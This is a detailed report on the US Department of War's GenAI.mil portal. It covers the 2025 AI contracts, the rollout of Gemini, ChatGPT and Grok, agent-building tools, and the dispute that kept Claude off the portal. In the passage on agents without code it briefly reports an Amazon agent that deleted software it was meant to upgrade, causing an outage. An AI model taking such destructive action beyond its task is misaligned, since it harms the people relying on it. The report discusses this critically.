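# The Pentagon's use of several AI suppliers on GenAI.mil

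## What GenAI.mil is and what changed on 31 August 2026

GenAI.mil is a website where US Department of War staff use commercial generative AI models for unclassified work. The department opened it on 9 December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, a version of the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. The department had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but left it out after a dispute with the company over limits on military use.

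The Department of War is another name for the Department of Defense, or "the Pentagon", and all three names remain in use. President Trump introduced "Department of War" by executive order in 2025, but only Congress can change the legal name, as Vincent (2026) explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* for the trade news site DefenseScoop.

### Who runs the portal and who uses it

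The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs GenAI.mil. The office, fully operational since 2022, combined several older Pentagon data and AI units and at first reported to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 the department moved it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025). CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) credits GenAI.mil's launch to another team in Michael's directorate, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell.

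About 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors are allowed to use the portal. They need a common access card (the department's identity card) and a computer on its unclassified network, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), an article from the Pentagon's own news service. They cannot use personal phones or laptops. By the department's count, 1.7 million people had used the portal at least once by the end of August 2026.

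In its first weeks, GenAI.mil had a chat window for Gemini under a green banner reminding users what they could and could not share. A side panel listed Grok, ChatGPT and Claude as coming soon, officials said in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. Users could upload a PDF, a Word file or plain text and ask questions about it, have the model search the web, or start a longer "deep research" task. By May 2026 the portal also had an image generator and a tool for making agents, which are models set up with instructions and files for a recurring job. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described one in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. Schaeffer's agent wrote a brief every morning on news about personnel recovery but could not email it to anyone, including Schaeffer.

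Since 31 August, users have been able to choose from three models. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, described this as the chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". One defense official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for working on text (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

### What may go into it

A great deal of the department's paperwork is neither classified nor public. The government calls much of it controlled unclassified information (CUI), which officials must protect from release. The data's owner decides what counts as CUI, under a Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) rule in STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024).

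DISA, which is the department's IT agency, also sets the scale that determines where such information may go. Each cloud service receives an Impact Level according to the sensitivity of the data it may hold. There are four in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), and the numbering skips 1 and 3:

| Impact Level | Data the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information without special controls |
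| 4 | CUI |
| 5 | CUI in need of stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

Anything above Secret falls under separate rules. All three models on GenAI.mil have Impact Level 5 (IL5), the highest level for unclassified data.

Accreditation is the approval a product needs before it may hold data at a given level. For a cloud service, DISA checks the supplier's security against a long list of requirements and, if satisfied, issues a provisional authorization. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* records one at IL5. Getting a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) onto the portal requires further work, which a former defense official who had worked on such tests described to Nextgov as "arduous". Engineers have to find the computing power, track users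 and their individual security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. While DISA builds this environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

The public versions of the same chatbots are unsuitable because CUI has to stay in an environment separate from the commercial one. The companies therefore had to prepare special versions, so signing an agreement with the department did not by itself give its staff access to a model.

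Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide to Marine Corps administration, describes what users may enter into GenAI.mil as of 29 November 2026. A clerk may enter a medal recommendation containing a Marine's name, rank and Defense Department ID number and ask for a cleaner draft. The clerk may not enter the Marine's medical record, even though it is also unclassified, or classified material at any level.

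The rules were stricter when the Marine Corps adopted the portal in January 2026. Its *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) allowed CUI but no personally identifiable information, so the medal recommendation could not have been entered. The current authorization covers 36 kinds of personal data, including Social Security numbers. One of the 36 is "medical information", but "protected health information" remains forbidden, and it is not obvious how a clerk could always tell the two apart. The guide advises against submitting data in doubtful cases.

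### The tools that came before

Before GenAI.mil, the department had NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) released in June 2024 and named after NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. In AFRL's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*, the laboratory's chief information officer, Alexis Bonnell, called it "a critical bridge" for people to use while the larger commercial tools went through security review. More than 700,000 people across the department tried it.

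The Army began developing CamoGPT in the autumn of 2023 and first deployed it the next spring, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*. CamoGPT draws on Army material such as doctrine and training documents and, unlike GenAI.mil, can handle some classified information.

These systems were only partly the military's own AI, although people often describe them that way. An Air Force spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* that NIPRGPT was a set of commercial tools that industry had put together with the laboratory. *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the underlying models included Gemini and Claude. So the choice in 2025 was mainly whether a service would assemble its own product around commercial models or the department would take the companies' products largely as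 they were.

Michael based his case for the second course on money and scale. He told reporters in December 2025 that consumers had far less AI available to them when the department set up the CDAO. Now, he said, four companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, people used the results on their phones every day, and the Pentagon was "just catching up". At the launch a day later, he said the department had "very little to show" for the past five years, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025).

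NIPRGPT had 700,000 users, but it also had problems. The Army blocked it from its networks in April 2025 over concerns about cybersecurity and data handling, and some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on something they already sold.

The services also wanted fewer overlapping tools, which the Marine Corps gave as its reason for moving general-purpose use to GenAI.mil. The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025, and by early February five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform, a Pentagon official confirmed in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*. The exception was the Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security and was building a tool called Ask Hamilton, though its staff could also access GenAI.mil.

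The Army joined the five but kept CamoGPT for research, along with a newer service, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace. The workspace gave soldiers access to more than 23 commercial models, a spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026).

At first, the new portal offered less choice than some other tools available at the time. In December 2025, a defense official who had followed the department's use of language models for years complained that the portal looked like "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

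The official was describing vendor lock, which is dependence on one supplier because changing to another would take too much time, money or work. Users faced a small version of this problem when NIPRGPT ended. They had about three weeks to move, their files did not transfer to GenAI.mil automatically, and the Air Force gave them no tool for exporting their work. By the CDAO's count, staff set up hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in its first six months, when Google was the only supplier. Anyone who wanted to leave Gemini would presumably have to rebuild some of that work elsewhere.

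### From the contracts to the launches

Officials had promised several models from the start. It took more than a year to get from the first contracts to a portal with three:

- Summer 2025: the department awarded separate contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the Musk company behind Grok, each worth up to $200 million.
- 9 December 2025: GenAI.mil opened with Gemini for Government.
- December 2025: the department signed an agreement with xAI to bring Grok to the portal, which it announced in Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*.
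- 9 February 2026: OpenAI announced a similar agreement for ChatGPT, in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).
- February 2026: President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security.
- 31 August 2026: the department launched ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government.

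Both launches came on Monday 31 August, though some accounts give the date as 1 September, when many people read about them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, covered them in Fortune on the Tuesday but correctly dated the announcements to the Monday. Grok's launch had less advance notice than ChatGPT's. Nextgov's report, published just before the ChatGPT announcement, still described Grok as having an agreement but no deployment.

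In its release on Grok, the Department of War listed "eliminating vendor lock" among the benefits of adding another model. An official told Vincent the same day that the department would keep building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock" so that it would not have to depend on one company.

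## The 2025 contracts worth up to $200 million each

Months before GenAI.mil opened, the department had signed agreements with all four companies whose models it planned to offer there: OpenAI in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each agreement could be worth at most $200 million, although news reports often call them $200 million contracts. The department began by committing just under $2 million to each. The agreements probably do not pay for everyday use of GenAI.mil, but no public document shows whether they do.

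### The four awards

The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's award, and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the other three. On almost identical terms, each company received a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" worth $200 million to develop prototypes of frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here means the department's administrative and business work.

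xAI does not appear on the July list, where the third company is AIQ Phase LLC, of San Francisco. The CDAO (2025) announced the same day that the July awards were going to Anthropic, Google and xAI, so xAI evidently signed through AIQ Phase.

| Supplier | Date of notice | Completion date in the notice | End date in later award data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | July 2026 | 15 June 2027 |
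| Anthropic | 14 July 2025 | July 2026 | 14 July 2027 |
| Google | 14 July 2025 | July 2026 | 14 July 2027 |
| xAI (as AIQ Phase) | 14 July 2025 | July 2026 | 14 July 2027 |

The later dates come from HigherGov, a website that compiles federal award data. According to its record of the award, *HQ08832590012*, OpenAI's agreement originally ran to 15 June 2026, and the department had extended it by a year by the end of March 2026. The record also shows a one-dollar increase in the agreement's listed value.

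For the other three contracts, the 2027 date already appeared in October 2025 data, in HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* for Google, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590015* for xAI. That date conflicts with the department's notice but fits Anthropic's description of its award as a "two-year" agreement. So none of the four should have expired yet, unless the department ended one early. It may have ended Anthropic's, which the October data would not show because it predates their dispute.

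The CDAO said it aimed to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of only answering questions. Breaking Defense (2025) described this as an attempt to go beyond the generative AI tools the office already provided.

OpenAI expected to work on the department's administration, including health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchases, and cyber defense. It also required every use to comply with its usage policies. Anthropic and the department later fell out over this type of condition. Google offered its own chips for training models, its Agentspace product for AI agents, and access to its US infrastructure, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

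### An agreement outside the usual rules

An other transaction agreement is legally binding, but it lets the department pay for research and prototypes without following all the regulations that govern traditional contracts, according to Calibre Defence's *Defence AI*. The name comes from the law, which allows "transactions" other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements.

An ordinary defense contract includes many standard terms on matters such as competition, accounting and subcontractors. In an other transaction agreement, the two sides negotiate many of these terms. For example, HigherGov lists all four AI agreements as exempt from the federal cost accounting standards, and none required a subcontracting plan. This makes it easier for a software company to sell to the military, but it also makes the terms depend more on what the department's negotiators asked for. GAO, which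 audits federal spending for Congress, lists monitoring performance, obtaining data rights and increasing competition among the long-standing challenges in government buying that also affect AI.

A prototype agreement can also lead to a much larger contract without a new competition. For example, the department's June list includes a contract worth up to $96 million for Booz Allen Hamilton to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy did not have to invite other bids because the work followed on from a prototype project. For the AI companies, the chance of a similar follow-on contract may be worth more than the initial payment.

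In August 2025, DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described the four awards as indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which the department orders services as it needs them. This seems to be a mistake, because the department used that label for many other awards on the same two lists but not for these.

The CDAO presented the awards as evidence that the department could buy "at the speed of emerging technology". Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, later told a House subcommittee that the office had cut the time it took to award other transaction agreements "from years to as little as 45 days" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). His claim covers the period since President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which came out days after the last of the four awards, so it does not apply to them. The 45-day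 figure is also a best case, and Stanley did not give an average.

### How much money the department committed

The department committed $1,999,998 at the time of each award, about 1% of the $200 million ceiling. Across all four companies, that came to $7,999,992 of a possible $800 million. The ceiling limits what the department may pay but does not oblige it to spend more than it has committed.

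Nine months later, the department had added almost nothing to OpenAI's total, which was still $2.0 million when the HigherGov record last changed, on 31 March 2026. The total for each of the other three companies was also $2.0 million in October 2025, though the department may have committed more to them since. HigherGov lists the potential value of each award as about $2 million rather than $200 million, presumably because its figures cover only the work that the department has agreed to buy.

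In January 2026, the department signed a $2.0 million prototype agreement with another AI company, C3.ai, according to HigherGov's *HQ0883269E003*, so $2 million may be a normal size for a CDAO prototype. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is 75% more than OpenAI had received in commitments under its "$200 million contract".

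### What pays for GenAI.mil

eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* called GenAI.mil "the fruition of a $200 million contract" with Google. Other reports were more careful. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026) and Quiroz-Gutierrez mentioned the contracts and the portal close together, but did not claim that one paid for the other.

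Most of the evidence suggests that the four awards were separate from the arrangements for general use of AI models. In its July 2025 announcement, the CDAO first described the awards and then explained how staff could get models for general use, through either the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace or the department's data platforms, which had models built in. The department was also working with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government.

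Five weeks later, GSA (2025) announced an agreement with Google for Gemini for Government, the product GenAI.mil later launched with. FedScoop reported that it would cost each agency 47 cents for one year.

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, seems to have confirmed this price in an interview at the time of the launch. He discussed the 47-cent deal and expected to pay market rates eventually, according to TBPN Digest's *Pentagon gives 3 million employees Gemini access for 47 cents, bans DeepSeek* (2025). The digest is a machine-made summary and may have details wrong, but the figure is too distinctive to be a coincidence.

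The offer's terms allowed the department to cover 3 million people for less than half a dollar. The price covered 1,000 users per agency, and an agency could add more at no cost during the promotion, according to *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, an account of the offer by the reseller Carahsoft. Google gained a very large customer and a chance to learn what the department's staff would do with AI.

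The source of the money is another reason to doubt that the 2025 awards fund the portal. All four drew on the budget for research, development, test and evaluation, which Congress provides separately from money for everyday operations. Research money is a more obvious fit for a prototype than for a chatbot serving millions of office workers.

A connection is still possible. Carahsoft also noted that Google could match the discount on other government contracts, so the department might have ordered Gemini for 47 cents through its July 2025 agreement. eWeek would then be right about which contract was used but wrong about the $200 million.

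Less information is available about the newer models. When OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the portal, it called this the "next phase" of its national security work and said it built on the CDAO pilot, but did not name a contract or a price. GSA has an agreement for Grok at 42 cents per agency (GSA, 2025) and later arranged discounted access to ChatGPT, which agencies pay for according to use. The department has not said whether it uses either arrangement for GenAI.mil.

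Besides licences, the department has to pay to run the portal, secure it and train people to use it. At least some of that money comes from its general AI budget. The fiscal year 2027 request includes "continued support for the GenAI.mil platform", according to GovCIO's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*.

The licences may also become much more expensive. Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov* gave 30 September 2026 as the last day to buy at the promotional price. If the department's year of cheap access began when the portal opened, it ends in December 2026.

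### Criticism of the awards

In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned how xAI had won an award. Her office (2025) cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's award "came out of nowhere", after the department had spent months considering other companies. Elon Musk had recently worked for the Trump administration and had access to sensitive contracting data, and Warren asked whether this had led to "inappropriate or undue consideration". On the day of the award, the department told Fortune (2025) that it was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies, without explaining how it had chosen them.

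The available data does not settle whether AIQ Phase was a late arrival. The company first registered as a federal contractor on 1 July 2025, two weeks before its award, according to HigherGov's *AIQ Phase LLC*. This is consistent with a late arrival, but a company new to government work might well register only when it expects a contract. HigherGov lists all four agreements as competed but does not give the number of bidders for any of them.

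The experts who spoke to DefenseScoop in August 2025 were more concerned about testing. DefenseScoop had asked the CDAO what it had done before the awards to check that the models were safe to use. A defense official replied by email that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work and was following "risk management practices". The official would not elaborate, and did not directly answer when asked whether the department had made any awards under the four deals, although the department had already published the $2 million commitments.

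Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, thought this was a poor answer to an easy question. Shanahan had been the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the offices the department combined to form the CDAO. He wished the official had said plainly that the CDAO would work with the companies on testing and evaluation. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because with them the government could do far more than use the models. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. The other three companies did not respond.

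Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was harsher. Khlaaf argued that proper testing takes much longer than the department had spent on these awards and that the four models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems. If the department trained a model further on military data, outsiders might be able to extract that data from the model's answers.

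Khlaaf also cited Grok, which had recently praised Hitler after xAI changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. To Khlaaf, the incident showed how easily a company or an adversary could alter a model the military relied on.

The disagreement is partly about what the department was buying. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental projects might not need this testing, but pointed out that the department had said these projects addressed "critical national security challenges". In the department's favor, a prototype is a reasonable way to find out whether a model works, and $2 million per company is consistent with an experiment.

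That defense is weaker once a model leaves the prototype stage. Khlaaf warned that even dull administrative uses carry risks, because small errors can accumulate and eventually affect intelligence or military decisions. Less than five months after the July awards, the department offered Gemini to 3 million people for administrative work. Gemini had IL5 accreditation by then, but that concerns the security of the data people enter and has little to do with whether the answers are correct.

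## Gemini: the only model for almost nine months

The department introduced GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a pop-up message on staff members' government computers. The message included a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their machines. Others at the Pentagon suspected a cybersecurity test, Lopez reported.

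Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cleared up the confusion with a video, posters and a memo to the whole department. In the memo, he told staff to log in, learn the tool and use it in their daily work "immediately" (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). Google's Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil until others were added, so following the order meant using Gemini.

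### First reactions

The CDAO offered free training to all staff at the launch, and Lopez's article gave the address of an online course. Yet a week later, people across the services told DefenseScoop that they had received no formal training and little guidance beyond a ban on entering personal data. These accounts could both be accurate, since everyone was ordered to use the tool but staff had to find the courses themselves. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use it until someone explained which tasks it was for.

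Others were pleased. An infantry corporal used Gemini to write standard operating procedures for his company, giving it an outline and the points he wanted covered, and said it raised things he had not considered. A senior Army official thought it was one of the best models the Army had received, if not the best. A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans got usable drafts, but they lacked military terminology and contained some "AI slop". The harshest critic, a defense official who knew the older tools, said people were "furious" that the portal could do less than the Air Force's NIPRGPT. These comments came from a handful of mostly anonymous people, so they show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

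Several users also asked whether Google would train its commercial models on what they typed. Google had said on launch day that it would not use the department's data to train its public models, according to Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025). That statement did not cover who could read users' prompts or how long they would be kept.

### What Gemini does on the portal

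The basic function is chat. A user types a request, Gemini writes a reply, and the portal saves the conversation so that the user can return to it, according to CDO Magazine's *US Marine Corps Adopts GenAI.mil as Official Enterprise AI Platform* (2026). A model that relies only on its training may lack information about a unit's own rules or last week's events, and it can produce a wrong answer that sounds confident (a "hallucination"). Gemini for Government can give the model better information in two ways.

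One is retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a supply officer uploads a long regulation and asks who may approve a purchase. The system searches the document for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer. This doesn't change the model, and the answer can still be wrong if the search misses the right passage or the model misreads it.

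The other is grounding in Google Search, which works in much the same way but draws on the web. Gemini reportedly puts citation markers next to what it takes from there. The CDAO said grounding "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" but gave no measurements.

The defense official who compared the portal with NIPRGPT thought this feature made matters worse. Earlier military tools searched documents that users had chosen. Gemini drew on web content unless the user switched that off, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy". New users would not know the setting existed. Google did not answer DefenseScoop's specific questions about it.

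The official's point is strongest for work that must follow a particular text. Web search helps with questions about recent public events, but an officer drafting from doctrine could end up with a website's paraphrase rather than the original.

Google also kept the model current while it was the portal's only supplier. Users got Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026, eight weeks after commercial customers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Google said it could move this quickly because it separates government data with software instead of building separate data centers.

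### Agents without code

On 10 March 2026, the department added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets people without programming skills make agents. The user describes a job in ordinary language, and the tool helps work out what the agent should do and then builds it. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the finished agent can use various data sources and carry out several steps, and its maker can share it with a team. Some ready-made agents are also available.

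Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, Google's announcement of the tool, suggested using agents to prepare reading for meetings, list action items after a call or draft award submissions. An official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) that some of the most popular agents write first drafts of after-action reports and of staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. A person is supposed to review each draft.

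Skeptics cited agents elsewhere that had done serious damage. One at Amazon reportedly deleted a piece of software it was meant to upgrade and caused a 13-hour outage. The Pentagon official responded by pointing to the agents' IL5 authorization, which covers data security, not behavior. Still, the comparison may not apply to GenAI.mil, where the agent Silas Schaeffer described in May could not send an email. A more likely problem is an error in a draft that nobody checks properly.

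### How the services took it up

Adopting GenAI.mil changed more for some of the five branches than for others. Captain Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform* that Marines had never had a service-wide tool of this kind. Airmen lost NIPRGPT, while soldiers kept other options. The Navy used the strongest wording, calling GenAI.mil the "mandated platform" for all its users, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*.

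In April, the Pentagon's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, told Nextgov that growth had been "organic" because the department did not prescribe how people used the tools. On the same day, Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Emil Michael's directorate, said leaders were "cattle-driving" everything in GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. Glassman's description fits better with Hegseth's order and the Navy's mandate, although staff largely chose which tasks to use Gemini for.

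Formal training reached only a small share of users. Google ran sessions and office hours with the CDAO, and by mid-June about 50,000 people had signed up for an hour-long course with the company, Michael said at an event recorded in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). That was about one in thirty of the portal's users to that point. The course had a waiting list, so limited places were at least part of the reason.

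In May 2026, the CDAO announced the GenAI.mil Task Force as a 180-day pilot. The task force places technical experts inside operational units to fit AI into the units' existing work, according to *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026). Army Captain Ryan Hetrick and Air Force Captain Anthony McHugh lead the task force.

The experts started at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that Michael's office said the experts were cutting workflows there "from days to minutes", but does not identify the workflows. Collins listed ChatGPT and xAI's model as already available on the portal, but Gemini was the only model the experts could have used on it at that time.

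### Claims of time saved

The best-known claim is Michael's statement at the Hudson Institute in June that a report to Congress needing 200 hours of staff time could be drafted in five. In the transcript, this reads more like an illustration, although news coverage treated it as a result. Michael was imitating a typical user discovering what the tool could do, and he did not name a report or mention any measurement. It is also unclear whether the five hours included checking the draft.

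The potential time saving is real but limited. According to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026), the department had to write about 1,400 reports for Congress in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If each of 1,400 reports a year took 195 fewer hours, the department would save around 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 full-time employees. Rogelberg also questioned the quality of the AI-assisted work, and the department did not respond to a request for comment.

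Glassman said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and told Glassman a week later that it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report.

Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee, in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, that nine writers at the XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a corps-level operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Such an order runs to more than 2,000 pages and normally takes six to nine months, so this was at least four times as fast. But Michael did not say whether anyone had compared the order's quality with that of earlier ones, or whether an exercise order is as demanding as one for a real operation.

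The department gave Nextgov two smaller examples. A user at Navy Recruiting Command built a database to manage personnel and accounts in three months instead of several years, which would save an estimated ten weeks of work a year. At the Defense Logistics Agency, a laboratory director cut the time for drafting statements of work "from weeks to hours" and helped secure $1 million in last-minute funding. Both are plausible uses of a language model, but the department chose the examples, and nobody has published a count of projects where Gemini saved no time.

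People could easily credit Gemini with another figure that belongs to an older tool, GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents. CDAO (2026) announced that GAMECHANGER would move to GenAI.mil on 26 June. The office said that the tool often cut research time "from months down to hours", referring to its use before the move. The same release also credited GenAI.mil with cutting many tasks "from months to days", but gave no examples.

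Glassman doubted that there would ever be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained from replacing typewriters with Microsoft Word. His doubt is reasonable for the department as a whole, but the gains on reports to Congress should be easier to measure, because many recur every year and the department could compare the staff hours before and after.

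### How many agents?

Officials gave very different counts of the agents on GenAI.mil within about three months. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported a lower count in July than the CDAO had given in June.

| Date in 2026 | Number | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Over 103,000 | Agents "built" | Breaking Defense |
| 14 May | Over 60,000 | Agents "deployed" through an "Agent Factory" | Stanley |
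| 23 June | "Hundreds of thousands" | Agents deployed in the portal's first six months | CDAO |
| 6 July | More than 100,000 | "Custom" agents | Edwards |

The April figure probably covers every agent anyone made, including tests, near-duplicates and abandoned ones. Stanley's lower number may cover only agents that staff had released for others to use. It may also have been out of date, since the user total in Stanley's testimony was 200,000 lower than the one Michael gave the same subcommittee that day.

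Growth could explain the June figure. Staff made about 20,000 agents a week in the first five weeks, and at that rate they would have passed 300,000 by late June. But the department was apparently already saying "hundreds of thousands" when it announced its classified-network agreements around the start of May, according to AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026). The number is unlikely to have doubled in two or three weeks. The department may also have included ready-made agents, or counted an agent once for each person who used it. Edwards's "custom" agents would then be a narrower group.

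These totals don't show how many agents people were using. The Pentagon official gave Breaking Defense a more useful figure: 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, with about 180,000 a week at that point. A session is one person using one agent once. With 103,000 agents, that is fewer than two sessions per agent each week, and because a popular agent can have thousands, many others must have been unused. Weekly use may have been falling by then, since 1.1 million sessions in five weeks is an average of 220,000 a week.

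### What depended on Google by August 2026

In May, Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said that more models would arrive within a few months, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). By then, users had sent Gemini more than 65 million prompts, and for many of them it was the first AI system they had been allowed to use at work. The habits they formed with Gemini are probably the easiest thing to carry over to other models, because someone who can ask Gemini to shorten a memo can ask ChatGPT to do the same.

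Google taught the main training course itself. When the new models arrived, the department offered separate training for each, Lopez reported. The CDAO was also adding GAMECHANGER's policy documents to the portal's AI tools, starting with Gemini Enterprise.

The agents depended on Google most of all. Staff had made them with Agent Designer, a Google tool, to run on a Google model, and the department did not say at the tool's launch whether it would work with ChatGPT or Grok, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’* (2026). How much work was at risk depends less on the disputed totals than on how many of the agents people used regularly, which the department has not published.

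## Claude: the model that was planned and then excluded

In December 2025, officials named Claude among the models that would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon never added Claude, because it and Anthropic could not agree on how the military could use it. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

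The dispute had its largest practical effect on the department's classified networks, where staff had relied on Claude for intelligence work and replacing it took until about October 2026. Claude had never been available on GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, so the department had nothing to remove there.

### How the talks began

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic started discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

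Security approval was probably not the obstacle. Claude had been authorized for data at Impact Levels 4 and 5 since June 2025, and Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic had also relaxed its rules for the military. By January 2026, its policy for department users allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. During the talks, it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

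Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Meanwhile, Hegseth turned the department's demand into a general policy. In a memo of 9 January 2026, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

That policy applied the same condition to a chatbot for office work as to a model for planning strikes. Most work on GenAI.mil, such as drafting medal recommendations, has nothing to do with either of Anthropic's limits. Surveillance is a possible exception, since a lot of personal information about Americans is unclassified. Still, Claude was left off the portal largely because of uses that would rarely, if ever, have come up there.

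### What each side wanted

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that a mistake could have grave consequences. That argument is about current models and could become outdated as they improve.

The argument about surveillance is harder to resolve with a better model. Anthropic believed that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, which existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold many scattered facts about a person, and a model could combine them in minutes where an analyst would need weeks. If the law does not cover this kind of surveillance, a promise to obey the law offers little protection against it.

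The department held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that within those limits the government decides, not a supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. As a practical example, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. A commander in the middle of an operation might not have time for that.

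Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Michael's example, if accurate, is still a good objection to the policy, because an exception that depends on a phone call gives the company some say over an operation, even if it never asked for a general right to approve operations.

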